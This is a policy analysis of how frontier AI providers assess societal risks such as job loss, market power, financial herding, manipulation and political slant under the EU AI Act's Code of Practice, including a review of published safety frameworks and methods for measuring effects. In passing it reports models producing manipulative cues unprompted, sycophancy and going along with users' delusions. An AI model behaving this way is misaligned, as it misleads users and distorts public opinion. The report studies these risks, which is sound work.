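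Estimates of AI's potential effect on work differ widely. One study classed up to 60% of jobs in advanced economies as exposed to AI, while another estimated that 20% of labour tasks in the United States were at risk of displacement. Exposure is a poor guide to unemployment because it also covers jobs in which AI helps people work faster.

Cecchetti and colleagues also note that technology has historically moved employment around without reducing it overall. Manufacturing fell from nearly a third of US jobs in 1948 to about 8.5% by 2008, and technological progress had almost no effect on the share of the population in work. This is a reason to doubt forecasts of permanent mass unemployment, but it is much weaker evidence about how a bookkeeper in her fifties will fare, or what happens if many occupations shrink at once.

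Job displacement passes the capability test more easily than herding or supplier failure. A model that can do a whole job puts more jobs at risk than one that can only draft emails, so the risk is plausibly higher for the most capable models even if the number of users stays the same.

The main problem is attributing effects to a particular model. Suppose employers use one model to replace 10,000 bookkeepers, and a rival model could do 95% of the same work. If the first model disappeared, employers would switch to the rival, and only about 500 of the jobs might return. A provider with a six-month lead might also cause job losses six months early. If every provider counted only the losses that would not have happened without its model, most of the 10,000 lost jobs would be missing from every provider's assessment.

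Röttger and colleagues set labour disruption aside because they treat it as a risk of AI in general, whereas the Act regulates specific models. They studied how to classify models, so their work doesn't settle what a provider must assess under Article 55. The distinction is still sensible, because governments have the employment statistics and control taxes, benefits and training. A provider could usefully report which occupations its model can largely automate, but it can't forecast employment across the EU from its own model.

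### Economic power

A developer can gain market power through a feedback loop that doesn't require frontier capabilities. The FSB describes how companies with more data can offer better services, which attract more users, who produce more data. The high cost of training a model also keeps new competitors out.

A model that speeds up AI research is a stronger case for coverage. If its developer uses it only internally, each improvement could help produce the next, and rivals without access could fall steadily behind. The risk would come from an advanced capability of one developer's model. The Code lists the ability to automate AI research among the possible sources of systemic risk.

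A provider would have to treat its own commercial success as a possible danger, though, and the obvious remedies would be to share its technology or slow down. Few companies would conclude that on their own, so an outside authority is better placed to judge whether a company has become too powerful.

### Do other EU laws make these assessments unnecessary?

Competition law is the natural tool against excessive market power, but EU law allows companies to hold a dominant position as long as they don't abuse it, and its rules on price-fixing require some form of coordination. If thousands of landlords independently ask the same assistant what rent to charge, rents could rise together without any agreement. Cecchetti and colleagues add that network effects make concentration in technology markets hard to tackle.

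The law that comes closest to covering dependence on suppliers is the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which aims to keep financial firms' computer systems running. Cecchetti and colleagues write that it applies to critical IT suppliers only for their cloud services. Even if DORA were read more broadly, its focus on keeping services available means it wouldn't address a model that works perfectly and gives every fund the same advice.

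Financial supervisors have strong tools against the consequences. They can make banks hold more capital, and exchanges can halt trading when prices move too far. Cecchetti and colleagues think these tools will probably be enough once authorities recalibrate them. New guidance also focuses on the firms that use AI. The Financial Stability Board consulted in June on 12 "sound practices" for senior managers (Investment Week, *FSB outlines guidelines for AI adoption by financial institutions*, 2026) and had issued a version of them by November (Hodge, *Financial Stability Board sets out 12 'sound practices'*, 2026).

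A provider could reasonably argue that it should leave financial stability to the EU authorities responsible for it, which have better data and can act on that data. But Cecchetti and colleagues explain that these authorities can't regulate AI providers, because the providers aren't financial institutions and most are based outside the EU. They also describe the AI Act as mainly protecting individuals. That is true of much of the Act, but its definition of systemic risk refers to society as a whole, so Article 55 could fill part of the gap they identify.

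Other laws don't remove the duty either. The Code's signatories recognise that other EU laws "complement" the Safety and Security Chapter. Hacker and colleagues also cite recital 118 of the Act, which lets companies presume that they have met certain AI Act duties if they already manage the same risks under the DSA. The presumption doesn't apply where a model poses significant systemic risks that the DSA doesn't cover.

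If an economic risk does meet the Act's definition of systemic risk, it makes sense to divide the work according to what each party can control. A provider can test whether its model gives different funds the same advice, and warn banks before withdrawing a version they rely on. It can't decide how much capital those banks should hold, so it needn't predict the next financial crisis in its assessment.

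## What have providers reported about societal risks?

Since the Code appeared, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI have added harmful manipulation to at least one of their published safety frameworks. Most of these companies say little about how they test for it. None lists discrimination, effects on democracy or dependence on AI as a systemic risk in addition to the Code's four.

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, including Microsoft and the French developer Mistral. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security Chapter, which is the relevant one here, and Meta is not listed.

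### Why manipulation is in the frameworks

Several companies wrote frameworks before the Code existed, mainly with catastrophes in mind. Anthropic now has two. Its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Its Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025 to meet a California law and other regulation, also covers harmful manipulation. OpenAI has a similar pair of documents.

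Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) added manipulation as a risk in a February update that followed the Code and two US state laws. xAI (2026) cites the Code for its four risk domains, whereas its December 2025 framework was built around malicious use and loss of control. Google introduced its own manipulation category in September 2025, two months after the Code came out.

The timing suggests that the Code's mandatory list had an effect, and that companies do less where the Code leaves the choice to them.

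| Company | Harmful manipulation | Published threshold | Other effects on society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Included, "exploratory" | One capability level, described in words | Economic power and instability, as possible results of automated AI research |
| OpenAI | Included, "exploratory" | None | No separate category |
| Anthropic | Included in the compliance framework | A tiered system | Studies discrimination and election integrity separately |
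| Microsoft | Included, methods still in development | None | Leaves bias and discrimination to its wider programme and its customers |
| xAI | Included | None | May identify further risks, but names none |

### Google's capability level

Google has published the most detailed tests of the five. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines a "critical capability level" for manipulation. A model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes contexts, reasonably resulting in additional harm on a severe scale compared with a world without generative AI. Google warns that research on manipulation is at an early stage and that the level may change substantially.

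Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how the company applied this level to one model. In the main experiment, 610 people in the UK gave their views on a topic, then either talked to a chatbot or read flashcards with common arguments. Google instructed the chatbot to argue for a set position and gave it a list of manipulative techniques it could use. It measured how participants' opinions changed and whether they were willing to sign a petition or donate to a related cause.

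Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, were more effective than the flashcards on most measures. The difference between the two models was not statistically significant, and the results were not near the threshold at which Google would investigate further. Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the critical level.

Under the level reading of "specific", a new model should be compared with an old one. This study does that, so it is useful evidence about whether manipulation is growing at the frontier. But it was too small to rule out modest effects. The chatbot condition had 421 participants and the flashcard condition had 189. If half of the flashcard group signed a petition, the study could reliably detect only a difference of about 12 percentage points or more. The effect assumed for the rent-cap lean was much smaller, at half a percentage point.

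In a second test, which was closer to ordinary use, a chatbot played a user who asked Gemini for help with a decision. In one version, Gemini had no instruction to persuade the user, but Gemini 3 Pro still produced manipulative cues more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google saw no evidence that this made the new model more effective, and said it would keep monitoring the behaviour. To judge the capability level, Google relied mainly on the experiment with people rather than this one, because the level is about misuse.

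Outside testers also sent the model about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and harm to democracy, with an emphasis on malicious users. They found few overtly harmful replies. This test would also have missed subtle political slant, such as an answer that puts the case for rent caps first.

### Audience size comes late in Google's process

Under Google's framework, a model that has reached none of the capability levels poses an acceptable risk and can go ahead. Google considers the scope of a release only when assessing the remaining risk from a model that has reached a level. A model just below the manipulation level would therefore be acceptable whether it had 4 million users or 40 million.

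The framework also lets Google take rival models into account. If a competitor already offers the same capability with weaker safeguards, Google may decide that its own release adds little risk. This reasoning makes sense when the risk comes from an attacker who could switch models, but it works badly for effects that several models share. If three companies' assistants all lean the same way, each company could cite the other two to argue that its own model adds little risk.

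Google recommends only moderate security against the theft of a highly manipulative model, partly because the harm would come relatively slowly and society could defend itself. That reasoning may be right for theft, but a slow change in opinion is also harder to notice.

The review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* considers the latest version an improvement but criticises its reliance on internal judgement with limited external accountability. Much of Google's work on manipulation does depend on internal judgement. Google lists "democratic degradation" among the possible harms, but limits its work to the high-risk domains that its own experts judged "least remote". The Gemini report doesn't name those domains, so readers can't tell whether they include elections.

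### OpenAI's two frameworks

In April 2025, OpenAI decided to handle persuasion outside its Preparedness Framework, the voluntary policy it uses for the most serious risks. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), OpenAI tracked biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement under the new version, and kept long-range autonomy and nuclear and radiological risks as research topics.

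The Code reintroduced manipulation three months later. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is also the public summary of its Framework under the Code, lists all four specified risks. It describes harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behavior", including election interference and other coordinated campaigns. Unlike the Code's definition, OpenAI's omits beliefs, though it mentions the manipulation of public opinion.

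OpenAI treats manipulation differently from the other three risks. It has three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, and estimates the probability and severity of those risks. It publishes no tiers for manipulation and says it is still in the early stages of developing an approach. It argues that monitoring after release and other safeguards around the model often deal with influence operations better than testing before release does.

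There is a good case for that view. A propaganda campaign's success depends on who runs it, how many accounts they have and whom they reach, and a test on an unreleased model reveals little about these factors. The field experiment on basic income found a similar gap between what a model can do in one conversation and what happens over weeks of use.

But monitoring for influence operations means looking for suspicious accounts. A political lean that appears in millions of normal conversations does not come from such accounts, so OpenAI would have to look for it in other ways, such as sampling answers to political questions. The Code also requires signatories to estimate their systemic risks and define tiers for the specified ones, with no exception for manipulation. It is hard to see from the published text how OpenAI meets those two requirements.

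The framework's general definition of systemic risk isn't designed for slow effects either. It covers "severe harm", such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. These examples don't exclude harm that builds up over time, but OpenAI's staff can't use them to decide how much gradual harm would count.

A smaller difference could matter for political slant. Under OpenAI's summary, the company can skip the six-monthly update of a Model Report if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, whereas the Code also mentions propensities and affordances. If further training gave a model a new political lean without making it more capable, OpenAI's version would not require the six-monthly update. The company might still need to update the report if the lean undermined its case for accepting the risks.

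On 31 July 2026, two days before the Commission gained the power to fine providers, OpenAI published *Advancing responsible AI across Europe*, a general account of its work under EU rules. It uses cybersecurity as its example of governance in practice and describes outside testing, system cards and labels for AI-generated media. The labels could help people recognise a faked video of a candidate, but the account doesn't mention manipulation, elections or political bias.

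### Microsoft's screening and xAI's word game

Microsoft first screens its most advanced models with benchmarks for general abilities such as reasoning, planning and software engineering, and does a deeper assessment only of those that show frontier capabilities. None of the benchmarks measures persuasion directly, and Microsoft is still researching how to test for manipulation and how to decide what level is acceptable. It says persuasion risks often come from particular products and interactions, and it bans customers from using its services to manipulate people.

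xAI has published a test and a score. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) uses MakeMeSay, a game that OpenAI included in the 2024 system card for its o1 model. One model tries to get another to say a secret codeword without using the word itself. It loses if the other model guesses the word or hasn't said it after 15 turns. Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games against a version of Grok 3 Mini, down from 13% for Grok 4. xAI concluded that the model did not pose significant risks from advanced persuasion.

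That conclusion is stronger than the test supports. The test involved no human participants, and tricking a small model into saying a word has little in common with changing a voter's mind. In the large British experiment, models persuaded people mostly by giving them many factual claims, which doesn't help in this game. The game also couldn't have detected Grok's "white genocide" claims, because it measures how well a model manipulates when told to, not what it tells users unprompted.

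xAI's June 2026 framework promises more. It commits the company to estimating the probability and severity of every systemic risk it identifies, and mentions surveys and community consultations as possible sources of information. But it has separate sections on addressing weapons, loss of control and cyberattacks, and none on manipulation.

### Few signs of self-identified risks

Of these documents, Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro comes closest to describing a wider societal risk. One of its scenarios for automated AI research is that large differences between developers could destabilise economies or concentrate economic power. Another is that AI progress could outpace the ability of institutions to adapt. Because there is no historical data for calculating these risks, Google instead tests whether the model can do machine-learning research. It found that Gemini 3 Pro was still well below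 the relevant threshold.

This approach is workable even though nobody can measure the risk directly, because the economic harm in the scenario depends on a capability that a company can test. It fails for the rent-cap lean, which isn't a capability.

Microsoft explains more openly than the others why it leaves some effects out. Its framework covers capabilities that could threaten national security or public safety on a large scale, and a broader programme handles everything else. Microsoft gives bias and discrimination as examples of risks that depend on the setting and local law, and expects companies that build products on its models to do further testing. Article 55 can still require Microsoft to assess a risk to fundamental rights or society that falls outside its framework.

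Anthropic similarly studies discrimination, child safety and election integrity, but lists them separately from the four risks in its compliance framework. Any of these companies may have considered such risks and decided they weren't systemic. The Code allows that, but the published frameworks don't explain any such decision.

*Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), by the research organisation METR, is a sample document for companies that want to follow the Code. Its imaginary developer promises to describe in its model cards which risks it considered and why it included or excluded each one. If a real provider did the same, a sentence or two on political slant would let outsiders check whether it had rejected the risk because older models are just as slanted, or had never considered it.

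### Could other tests count as evidence?

Outside their systemic-risk work, companies also study effects on society. Anthropic reports research on political even-handedness, discriminatory outputs and the emotional impact of AI. Its Economic Index, which had six editions by July 2026, uses millions of anonymised conversations to track how people use Claude at work.

Some of xAI's tests of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, are relevant to public opinion. The company made pairs of prompts by adding opposite user beliefs to real questions. In one pair, both users ask about UFO sightings, but one thinks aliens are real and the other doesn't. Grok 4.20 gave substantially different responses in 35% of the pairs, almost the same rate as Grok 4.

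An assistant that behaved this way when asked about a rent cap would give supporters one answer and opponents another. Its answers could be balanced on average while both groups became surer of their views. A test that only counts which side the assistant puts first would miss this, so a company worried about public debate would also need to test whether the answers change with the user's views.

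xAI reports these results under loss of control, and describes sycophancy as a non-catastrophic harm. The same section includes a test of whether the model goes along with a user's persistent delusions. Grok 4.20 did so in 2% of cases, compared with 8% for Grok 4.1. This is relevant to public mental health, one of the Code's examples of a possible further risk.

The Code does not prevent a company from using such results. They would matter most when the company lists possible risks, because a company that had measured a clear political slant could hardly omit the subject in good faith.

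The results would be weaker evidence for the later steps. An even-handedness test might compare a model's best case for a rent cap with its best case against one. This would show whether the model treats the two sides alike, but not whether readers change their minds. A test for replies that encourage emotional reliance doesn't show how many users come to depend on the assistant. The Economic Index, by contrast, can show actual use, such as many bookkeepers using Claude, but by itself it can't show whether their employers then hired fewer people.

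If the company decides the risk isn't systemic, it can leave these results out of its Model Report, even if it has already published them elsewhere.

### What the companies don't have to publish

The AI Office receives the full Frameworks and Model Reports, while the public may see only summaries, or nothing. A summary might leave out details that the full Framework must include. For example, the text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute requires a company to estimate, for each risk that has tiers, when its models will exceed the highest tier they have reached so far.

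A company may therefore have assessed political slant without publishing the assessment. Explicit statements are better evidence than the lack of a public assessment. OpenAI writes that it currently estimates the probability and severity of the other three risks, and that its approach to manipulation is still at an early stage. Unless its practice has changed since, any confidential report is unlikely to contain a finished estimate for manipulation.

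A provider that has published no safety policy may still have a Framework. Mistral, for example, was not among the twelve companies that METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed in December 2025 as having published frontier safety policies. Mistral has signed the Code, so it must have a Framework if it has a model in the systemic-risk class, but the entire document could be confidential.

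Meta, by contrast, has a Frontier AI Framework but has not signed the Code. It was on METR's list, and the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) records a version of the framework from July 2025, the month the Code came out. Because Meta is not a signatory, it can propose its own way of assessing manipulation under Article 55, which doesn't require it to publish the assessment.

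## What could a provider measure?

To estimate whether its assistant is shifting opinion on rent caps, the company needs to know how far the answers lean, how many people read them and how much they change the average reader's opinion. It can get the first two figures fairly easily from its own model and records. It has to study people to get the third, often for weeks.

Tests for dangerous capabilities don't help much to measure societal-scale effects. Röttger and colleagues argue that detecting the effects of wide use requires different methods. They expect these effects to be less severe than a catastrophe but "almost certainly materialising right now". They infer this from how many people use AI models, not from measured changes in what people believe.

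The Code names several methods that could supply such measurements, mostly as examples from which a signatory can choose:

| Method | Where the Code names it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tests over many prompts | Measure 3.2, as question sets and benchmarks | Computing time, and agreeing on what counts as balanced |
| Analysis of usage logs | Measure 3.5, as privacy-preserving logging | Users' privacy |
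| Randomised trials | Measure 3.2, as evaluations of a model's "effects"; Measure 3.5, as support for scientific study | Payments to participants and months of work |
| Staged release | Measure 5.1, as a way to reduce risk | Later access for some users |
| Panel surveys | Measure 3.1, as surveys | Questioning the same people repeatedly |
| Expert and community consultation | Measures 3.1 and 3.5 | Staff time |

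### Testing answers in bulk

Detecting the lean on one question about rents takes roughly 780 answers. At that rate, testing 200 policy questions in each of the EU's 24 official languages would take about 3.7 million answers. A large provider can handle that volume. If each of the assistant's 40 million users has one conversation a week, the assistant already handles more than 5 million conversations a day.

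Running so many tests produces false alarms. With 4,800 combinations of question and language and a 5% error rate, about 240 would look slanted even if the assistant were neutral. The company could demand stronger evidence for each combination, which takes more answers. Or it could average the results across combinations, but then a left-wing lean on rents might cancel out a right-wing lean on taxes.

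A simple program can count how often each side comes first. Deciding whether "protects tenants" is a fair description of a rent cap takes judgement, and a company would probably have to leave millions of such judgements to another AI model, which may lean the same way as the model being tested. People with opposing views on rent caps could check a sample of its judgements.

Under Appendix 3 of the Code, evaluations must match the model's expected use, including its access to tools. For example, an assistant that remembers earlier conversations may answer a landlord differently from a tenant, and a tester who uses only new accounts would miss the difference.

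Existing benchmarks are little help. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to sort 194,955 questions from six benchmarks by the capabilities and propensities in the Code. In an earlier check on 597 questions, the model's agreement with human experts was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

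On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned the tendency to hallucinate and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance, though a question can count towards both. Only 642 questions, about 0.3% of the total, concerned the ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive. No questions covered automated AI research, collusion between models or conflict between them, so these benchmarks also wouldn't measure whether trading models push a market in the same direction.

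Prandi and colleagues nevertheless report that 88.2% of the questions are relevant to harmful manipulation. About 94% of that figure comes from questions on hallucination and discriminatory bias, which they treat as components of manipulation. They also add the categories together, so they may count some questions twice. The figure is a poor guide to whether anyone has tested for persuasion, since a model that gets its facts right can still be very persuasive.

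Their list has 13 capabilities and nine propensities, one fewer of each than the final Code. The missing capability is the one that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights". Political slant has no entry of its own in either list. The closest entry is discriminatory bias, and 96.4% of the questions on it came from a single benchmark. That benchmark covers nine protected characteristics and mostly reflects Western ideas of them.

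Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that companies also run specialised tests they don't publish, so the gap in actual testing may be smaller. But a company that wants to measure political slant will have to write most of the questions itself.

### What people actually ask

A provider can see from its usage logs which questions people ask and what the assistant answers. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* summarises a study by the company's economists and David Deming of Harvard. *What ChatGPT Users Want* reports that the researchers examined 1.58 million messages drawn at random from more than 1.1 million conversations.

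The HBS AI Institute's *Here's What People Actually Do With ChatGPT* describes how researchers studied ChatGPT use without seeing any messages. Identifying details were removed first, and AI classifiers then sorted the text by topic and purpose. An outside company held the data on users' jobs and demographics, and the researchers could run only aggregate queries approved in advance.

Users sought information or advice in about 49% of messages and asked ChatGPT to complete a task in 40%. The first group is more relevant to public opinion because people who ask for advice are more likely to take the answer as guidance.

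Suppose the company behind the slanted assistant did a similar study. With one conversation a week per user, it would have about 2 billion conversations a year. If 2 million of those were about rent caps, a random sample of 1.1 million would contain roughly 1,060 of them, enough in principle to detect the lean. But if 1% of the rent conversations came from a city about to hold a referendum, the sample would contain only about ten from that city. Those would be too few to rely on, so the company would have to search its logs for the topic rather than use a random sample.

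Even a large study leaves people out. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* lists business and education accounts, people under 18 and people who weren't logged in as exclusions. It also warns that classifiers make mistakes with nuanced or multilingual conversations, which is a serious problem in the EU, which has 24 official languages.

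OpenAI now publishes usage data regularly. Its *Signals individual data* (2026) covers messages up to September 2026, and *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026) adds data on 165 work activities in nearly 100 countries. Researchers can compare this data with economic indicators, for example to see whether hiring of junior analysts falls fastest where people use ChatGPT most for analysing business data. Such a pattern would be a reason to look further, but a weak economy could explain it just as well.

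### Looking for harm in the logs

Anthropic has used logs to look for possible harm. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude to find those that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement or lead the user to act against their own values. In one of their hypothetical examples, a person asks an AI to draft a public comment on a plan to clear a forest, and submits a text that doesn't reflect what they think.

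The most common severe problem, a risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health. Sharma and colleagues use the word "potential" because they could analyse only single transcripts and usually couldn't see what users believed or did afterwards. In some cases they could, such as when users sent messages Claude had drafted and later said they regretted it.

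In a separate set of conversations that users had given feedback on, moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. New models could have caused the rise, but so could growing trust in AI or a change in who sends feedback. Any attempt to track a slow effect through logs would have the same problem, because the model, its users and their habits all change at once.

Users also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Measure 3.5 lists end-user feedback as a way to monitor a model, but this result suggests that good ratings are not evidence that a conversation was harmless to the user. Users who already support rent caps may well like an answer that is slanted toward their view.

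Anthropic's method works best for problems that a classifier can recognise in a single transcript. To find a lean towards one side, the company would have to record which side came first in thousands of answers and compare the totals.

A provider can collect logs at almost no cost, but analysing them can expose users, and EU data-protection law treats political opinions as especially sensitive. *CanaryBench* (2026) examines how summaries of grouped conversations can leak identifying details. For example, if a summary about anxiety medication includes an email address, anyone who knows the address can connect its owner with a mental health problem. The paper recommends several layers of redaction, including manual review. For published totals, it suggests differential privacy, which adds random noise so that nobody can infer whether a particular person is in the data.

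Outsiders can also collect conversations if users agree. For Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, 73,852 people in the United States shared their ChatGPT conversations for a year, giving researchers 3.4 million to analyse. The researchers found that interest in politics follows the news. They used a language model to analyse the person's side of each conversation, so the results show what people asked but not whether the answers were politically slanted. People who volunteer to share their conversations may also differ from those who don't.

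### Trials that follow people for weeks

A provider can't tell from logs whether an assistant changed anyone. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025) therefore combined log analysis with a randomised trial. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab collaborated on the project.

In the log analysis, Phang and colleagues used classifiers to search more than 3 million conversations for signs of emotional attachment. They also followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode for three months. Most of these users showed such signs rarely or never, but a small number showed them in more than half of their conversations. The researchers warn that a platform-wide average could hide an effect on so few people.

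The researchers recruited 2,539 people for the trial, of whom 981 finished. Participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days and received $100 for completing the study. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics, which made nine groups of about 109 people.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports that people who used the chatbot for longer each day were lonelier at the end of the study, spent less time with others and depended on the chatbot more. Participants chose how long to use it, so this doesn't prove that longer use caused the loneliness. Across all groups, people became slightly less lonely and also socialised less. Every group used ChatGPT, so there is no way to tell whether it caused these changes,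 and the holidays or the season may have caused them instead.

A trial from November 2026 had a better comparison. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The 14-day group became less lonely than the one-day group, and the difference remained two weeks after they returned to AI. The 14-day group also met more people in person and spent more time socialising.

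This is good evidence that ordinary use can have a gradual social effect. Of the participants, 84.4% used AI mostly for productivity, not for company. During the break, some asked other people for help with tasks they would normally have given to an AI. Asking an AI for help with a spreadsheet once is harmless, but many such requests may replace conversations with colleagues.

The result is not conclusive. The effect on loneliness was small (coefficient −0.10, p = 0.03), and participants knew which group they were in. They also gave up all AI assistants, so Zhao and colleagues measured the effect of AI assistants in general, not of any one model.

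### How many people would a trial of the lean need?

Opinions need a different trial, and a slight lean needs a very large one. Suppose the company gives one group of people its usual assistant and another group a balanced version, and then asks everyone to rate their support for rent caps from 0 to 100. The number of people it needs in each group is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*σ*/*δ*)²

where *σ* is the standard deviation of people's ratings and *δ* is the shift the company wants to detect. The 1.96 comes from accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of catching a real effect. If *σ* is 25 points and *δ* is 0.5 points, *n* is 2 × 7.84 × 2,500, or about 39,200 people per group.

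The whole trial would need about 78,400 people, roughly 25 times as many as the eight-week field experiment on basic income. At $100 each, payments alone would come to $7.8 million. If only 39% finished, as in the OpenAI and MIT trial, the company would have to recruit about 203,000. A company with 40 million users might be able to pay for that, but it would learn about only one policy question.

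Some choices in the design make a large difference:

- **Asking people before and after.** If the first rating predicts the second well (a correlation of 0.8), the number falls to about 14,100 per group.
- **Asking how people would vote.** Answers to a yes-or-no question vary more than ratings. If opinion is evenly split, detecting a shift of half a percentage point takes about 156,800 people per group.
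- **Including users who never ask about rents.** Only 2 million of the 40 million users do. If the others don't change, the average shift falls to 0.025 points, and each group needs about 15.7 million people.

A company could run a cheaper trial by testing an exaggerated lean. For example, the positive account of social media in the basic-income experiment moved views by 0.168 standard deviations. That would be 4.2 points on this scale, which a trial could detect with about 560 people per group. If the company estimated that its own model's lean was a tenth as strong, it could assume an effect of about 0.4 points and multiply that by the number of people who ask about rents. This assumes that a tenth of the lean has a tenth of the effect, which may not hold. Readers might resist a mild slant less because they don't notice it, or a mild slant might have no effect.

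A trial that finds no effect can still be useful if it is large enough. With 5,000 people per group and no observed difference, the company could rule out an average shift of more than about 1 point. That might be precise enough for a national election but not for a very close referendum.

To find out whether an assistant narrows public debate, researchers have to measure the whole group and not just each person in it. They could ask people to write to their council about rents, some with the assistant and some without. To use invented numbers, people writing without it might make three arguments each and 40 different ones as a group, while people using it might make five each but only 15 different ones as a group. Scoring the letters one at a time would show an improvement but miss that the council was hearing fewer ideas.

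The company would also need consent. Phang and colleagues believe that users should know about and agree to any experiment on their emotional well-being, and the same should apply to experiments on political views. Asking for consent could change the results, though, because people who know that a company is studying their opinions on rents may read the model's answers more critically.

The Code also lists simulations. A provider could cheaply simulate thousands of users discussing rents with its assistant, but it would first need evidence that the simulated users change their minds as real people do.

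### What a trial still misses

Even a trial with 39,200 people per group could give the wrong answer for society, because people influence one another. Suppose the assistant moves its users by 0.5 points, and they then persuade friends in the comparison group, who move by 0.2 points. The measured difference would be 0.3 points, which understates the effect on users and leaves out the effect on their friends. Researchers could reduce the problem by assigning whole towns instead of individuals, but they would need many towns, and people could still influence relatives elsewhere.

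Rival models are harder to deal with. If people in the comparison group use another assistant that also leans towards rent caps, both groups' opinions may shift by the same amount, and the trial will find no effect. That result would be correct about what this company's assistant adds but badly wrong about whether AI is changing opinion.

Comparing users with people never exposed to AI would avoid this, but such people are getting harder to find. Those who still avoid AI may differ from users in age, income or politics, and they read articles and emails that other people wrote with it. The 14-day break gives researchers a temporary substitute. It works for loneliness, which can change within days, but someone who came to support rent caps last year will probably still support them after two weeks without AI. Finding no change would not show that AI had never influenced them.

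The length of a trial is another problem. Phang and colleagues caution that 28 days may be too short to see any meaningful change, but a company might replace the model before a year-long trial ended. The result would still be useful if the new model leaned the same way, which the company could check by testing the new model's answers.

### Releasing a model in stages

Measure 5.1 of the Code suggests gradually expanding access to a model as a way to reduce risk. A company that does this could create a comparison group with little extra work by choosing at random which accounts receive the new model first. The other accounts would serve as the comparison group until they received it too.

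The method is particularly attractive for correcting a lean. The company could give half of its accounts the more balanced version a month early. Nobody would get a worse assistant than before, so there would be less reason to object on ethical grounds than if the company deliberately introduced a slant. The logs don't show what users think about rents, so the company would still have to ask them, and many wouldn't reply.

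Withholding a model from a whole country is less informative. If a company released its assistant everywhere in the EU except Portugal, opinion there might develop differently because of Portuguese politics rather than the assistant's absence. A poll of 1,000 people also has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, far more than the likely effect of the assistant's lean. And people in Portugal could use a rival model, as could users anywhere waiting for a new version.

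Staged releases rarely last long enough to reveal effects that take years to develop, because a company loses customers while it waits. They are better suited to effects that appear within weeks, such as a change in how often people ask the assistant whom to vote for.

### Surveys and consultations

In a panel survey, the same people answer questions repeatedly, which makes it possible to follow their opinions for years. The panel can also include people who use rival models or no AI. It could show, for example, whether support for rent caps rises faster among people who often ask an AI about politics than among those who don't.

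It would be much harder to show why. Tenants might use the assistant more than landlords do and also be quicker to support a cap when rents go up. Phang and colleagues found a similar problem in their data. People who socialised little at the start used ChatGPT more, and people who used it more saw their social lives get worse. Yet those who started with the least social contact tended to improve. One likely reason is that people who score unusually low once tend to score closer to the average the next time, whatever they do in between.

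Surveys are also less precise than their size suggests. With 5,000 users and 5,000 non-users, a panel could reliably detect only differences of about 1.4 points or more on the 100-point scale, almost three times the assumed effect of the lean. The Act's duties also concern models, and respondents often don't know which model they use. Röttger and colleagues point out that somebody may know they use ChatGPT without knowing which version of which model is behind it.

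A provider could link survey replies to conversation logs. OpenAI did this with a survey that drew 4,076 replies, but it compared replies with conversations for only about 400 people, partly because its classifiers worked only in English. The survey was optional and appeared only on ChatGPT's website, although ChatGPT's voice mode had started on phones.

Consultation is cheaper than any of these studies. Measure 3.1 mentions expert panels, interviews with lay people and community consultations, including on how models affect vulnerable groups, and Measure 3.5 adds regular talks with the people affected. A tenants' association and a landlords' group in Lisbon could point out partisan-sounding phrases in the assistant's Portuguese answers that the company's engineers in California would be unlikely to notice.

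These groups could help set the standard for the tests. If both sides accept an answer as fair, the company has a better reason than its own opinion to call it balanced. The choice of groups matters, because a company could consult only people likely to approve. The groups also can't say how many people have changed their minds.

### When the model is in somebody else's product

Most of these methods are easiest for a company that runs its own assistant. If a publisher builds a research tool for 300,000 readers on the same model, the provider may see only one business customer. Röttger and colleagues warn that counting the customers who connect to a model directly can greatly understate how many people use it. The provider also may not see the finished tool or the instructions the publisher has added.

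Other companies may also host the model. Amazon offers access to Anthropic's Claude, for example, and the hosting service Replicate runs Meta's Llama models. Each host can count its own users, but the developer may not have the total.

The Code mostly allows for this limit. Measure 3.5 requires a company to monitor a model inside its own assistant, but there is no equivalent duty for other companies' products. Measure 10.1 requires a detailed description of how the model is built into AI systems, but only as far as the signatory knows. A recital encourages agreements to share information with licensees and other companies in the value chain. A provider could use such an agreement to ask its largest customers to run the same test for slant on their own logs and send back only the totals, so that the provider never sees their users' conversations.

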